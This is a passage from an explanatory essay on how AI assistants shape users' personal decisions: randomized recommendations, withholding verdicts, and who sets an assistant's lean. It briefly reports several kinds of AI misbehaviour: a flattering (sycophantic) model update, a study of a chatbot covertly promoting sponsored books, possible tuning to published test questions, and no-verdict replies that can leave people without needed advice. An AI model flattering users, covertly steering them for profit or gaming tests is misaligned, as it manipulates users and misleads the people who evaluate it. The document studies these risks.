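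| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who accept the default | 61% | 54% |
| Variance of output, compared with tastes | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Share of a small bias that reaches the average output | 40% | 25% |

Most people still accept the default, but those who do explain what they want give more detail. In simulations by Castro and colleagues, the tools work best when they help the people with the most unusual preferences. The researchers also found that training an assistant to slightly over-represent such preferences can make users better off overall. Leaving out unusual views has the opposite effect, because it harms the people who hold them and barely helps the majority, who would have accepted the default anyway.

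Better controls seem to help. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) describes a test in which people tried to get a model to reproduce something it had already made. They did poorly, but simple image-based controls more than doubled their improvement. In the user study in *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), people adjusted a chatbot's preferences on matters such as cost and ambiance. The chatbot's preferences then matched their own better than when they used written prompts alone, though the correlation was a moderate 0.44. Such controls are easier to design for choosing a restaurant than for deciding whether to leave a marriage.

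Someone who finds it hard to explain what they want could react to several concrete plans instead. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) models this choice for shopping. If the assistant draws its suggestions at random from its beliefs about the customer, the customer generally does best by combining telling it more with looking at more suggestions. If the assistant samples optimally, the customer should rely only on whichever of the two takes less effort.

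All of this leaves the work to the user, so it helps least when people don't know that their situation is unusual or are too distressed to describe it.

### Giving different people different answers

A company could also vary the advice deliberately. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares a predictable algorithm to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. Some customers accept the suggestion, while others ignore it and choose for themselves. Banchio argues that it is better to vary the order, since the waiter doesn't know the customers' tastes.

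The paper shows how much randomizing the order of recommendations helps. Suppose an assistant's owner gains 3, 2 or 1 depending on which of three restaurants the user chooses, and the assistant recommends them one at a time until the user accepts one. A fixed order guarantees the owner only 50% of what it could have gained by knowing the user's tastes. Starting with the most profitable restaurant four times in seven and the next most profitable three times in seven raises the guarantee to 71% on average. With n options, the best random order always guarantees more than 1/(n − 1) of what the owner could have gained with that knowledge.

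These guarantees protect the owner's gains, not the user's. Banchio and colleagues allow that the owner might value something like safety or fairness, but they describe their work as a theoretical exercise and make no claims about policy. They also find that if users take recommendations at face value and never look elsewhere, the company does best by showing only its most profitable option. If users might leave, it has to show every option some of the time.

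Assistants could also vary their advice for users' own benefit. When an assistant can't tell which of two options suits a person, varying its answers between users keeps a whole population from moving the same way. This would help the job-seekers who crowded into one town. It would also give researchers the random differences they need to measure the effects of advice.

Varying the advice at random gives some people a worse recommendation. Suppose leaving is right for 60% of the people who describe a certain situation, and the assistant can't tell which ones. If it always recommends leaving, it is right 60% of the time. If it recommends leaving to a random 60% and staying to the other 40%, it is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

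Randomising advice could also be unfair. Two workers with the same savings and the same bad manager could get opposite advice, and the one who suffers for it could blame only chance. Levitt's participants at least chose to toss a coin. A company is responsible for any randomness it adds on purpose, even though friends give inconsistent advice and assistants' replies already vary at random. A better compromise would be to show everyone the same options and reasons and randomise only the order, which would spread any advantage of coming first across the options without hiding any of them.

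### Helping people decide without deciding for them

Cheng and colleagues propose that assistants give fewer verdicts. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, the assistant could describe the programmes or help the person think it through, without saying yes or no. This would limit all three effects by reducing how much of the assistant's view people hear, although the facts it selects could still sway their decisions.

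Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of reducing verdicts. They added an instruction saying that the user wanted to work the matter out themselves, and they separately trained four small open models on pairs of replies in which the better one gave no verdict. Both methods reduced verdicts by similar amounts. The researchers also let models predict what the user wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that the user wanted a fast answer 47% to 58% of the time, compared with 0% to 8% for the open models.

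Automatic quality scores fell most for the models that gave the fewest verdicts, partly because those models asked more clarifying questions. People penalized replies without a verdict less than the automatic scores did. When 198 participants compared replies, they preferred the one without a verdict 46% of the time. When asked which reply would help them develop their own interpretation, they chose it 53% of the time, which is not clearly different from chance. The researchers did not test whether either kind of reply led to better decisions.

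Users disagree about how much direction they want. Of the 52 people who shared their chat histories, 24 wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and being helped to reach their own conclusion. Another 22 leaned towards being helped to reach their own conclusion, and six towards being told what to do.

The main complaint against this approach is that it fails people who have no other adviser. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may need to hear that they should appeal by Friday, and could lose the case if the assistant only lists considerations. An assistant that never recommends anything may also leave common mistakes uncorrected, as the reflective chatbot did in the British trial on faulty reasoning.

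Anthropic plans to develop tests of how Claude handles high-stakes questions, especially when people have nowhere else to turn. Assistants can also misjudge what someone needs by giving advice they don't want. In the benchmark by Ariel and Laban, the worst model offered solutions to 41.9% of people who had asked only for comfort.

Much of the conflict disappears if the assistant is more direct on questions that depend less on the person's values. It can say plainly that a deadline is binding or that chest pain needs a doctor, but whether to have a child depends almost entirely on those values. Quitting a job falls in between. The assistant could tell someone that their savings will last two months and still leave the decision to them, though choosing to mention the savings would lead some people to stay.

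### Who should choose the style?

Companies make most of these choices now. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values the company wants Claude to have. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that company's equivalent document, which includes instructions to be objective and avoid sycophancy. In an earlier post about it, OpenAI said that its models should avoid steering users with an agenda and help them make their own decisions.

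Companies have good practical reasons to keep this role. They hold the conversation records, can test a change before release and can undo a mistake quickly, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update. But they may also profit from steering people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot promoted these books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% when search results promoted them, and most didn't notice the promotion.

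OpenAI has committed not to optimise replies for revenue, and never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. These promises cover deliberate choices, but an assistant can favour one option without anyone intending it. Suppose half of human advisers would tell a certain worker to quit, and the assistant does so 55% of the time. Each reply could follow every rule, and the difference would show only in a count of many replies. OpenAI's published tests check whether its models follow the rules in a range of scenarios, but they do not measure what users do afterwards.

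Users have the strongest claim to decide how an assistant advises them about their own lives. OpenAI lets them change many default behaviours, including tone and point of view, and says it does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But most people may never change the defaults, and those who do may choose an assistant that agrees with them. Suppose everyone leaning towards quitting picked an encouraging assistant and everyone leaning towards staying picked a cautious one, each shifting its users by 0.1 standard deviations. The average wouldn't move, but people would move further in the direction they already leaned, and the share at each extreme would rise from 2.3% to 2.9%.

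A regulator could protect people whom neither the company nor the user has reason to consider, such as a job-seeker who loses a place to someone following an assistant's advice. It could also hold every company to the same standard, so that none lost customers by flattering them less. But a government that decides how assistants talk about marriage or work could gain influence over millions of private decisions, and users couldn't avoid a bad rule by switching to another assistant.

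Companies could also give the public, who live with the results, a more direct say. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes an early attempt, in which about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot and proposed their own. The company sought a sample that was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. But a majority can favour a tilt that harms a minority, and Americans can't speak for users in Korea or Brazil. More recently, Anthropic has consulted scholars of different traditions about Claude's character, which broadens the advice it gets, but the company still decides.

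People who disagree about who should choose the tilt could still agree that companies should measure and publish it. A company could report, for each kind of decision, how often its assistant recommends a change and how often human advisers do. Users could then pick an assistant knowing which way it leans, and regulators could see whether all the major assistants lean the same way. The figures would have to cover users who want a change, users who don't and users who don't say, because an assistant's tendency to agree with users could otherwise hide its tilt. Companies might also train their models to do well on any published test questions, so outside auditors would need to keep some questions secret.
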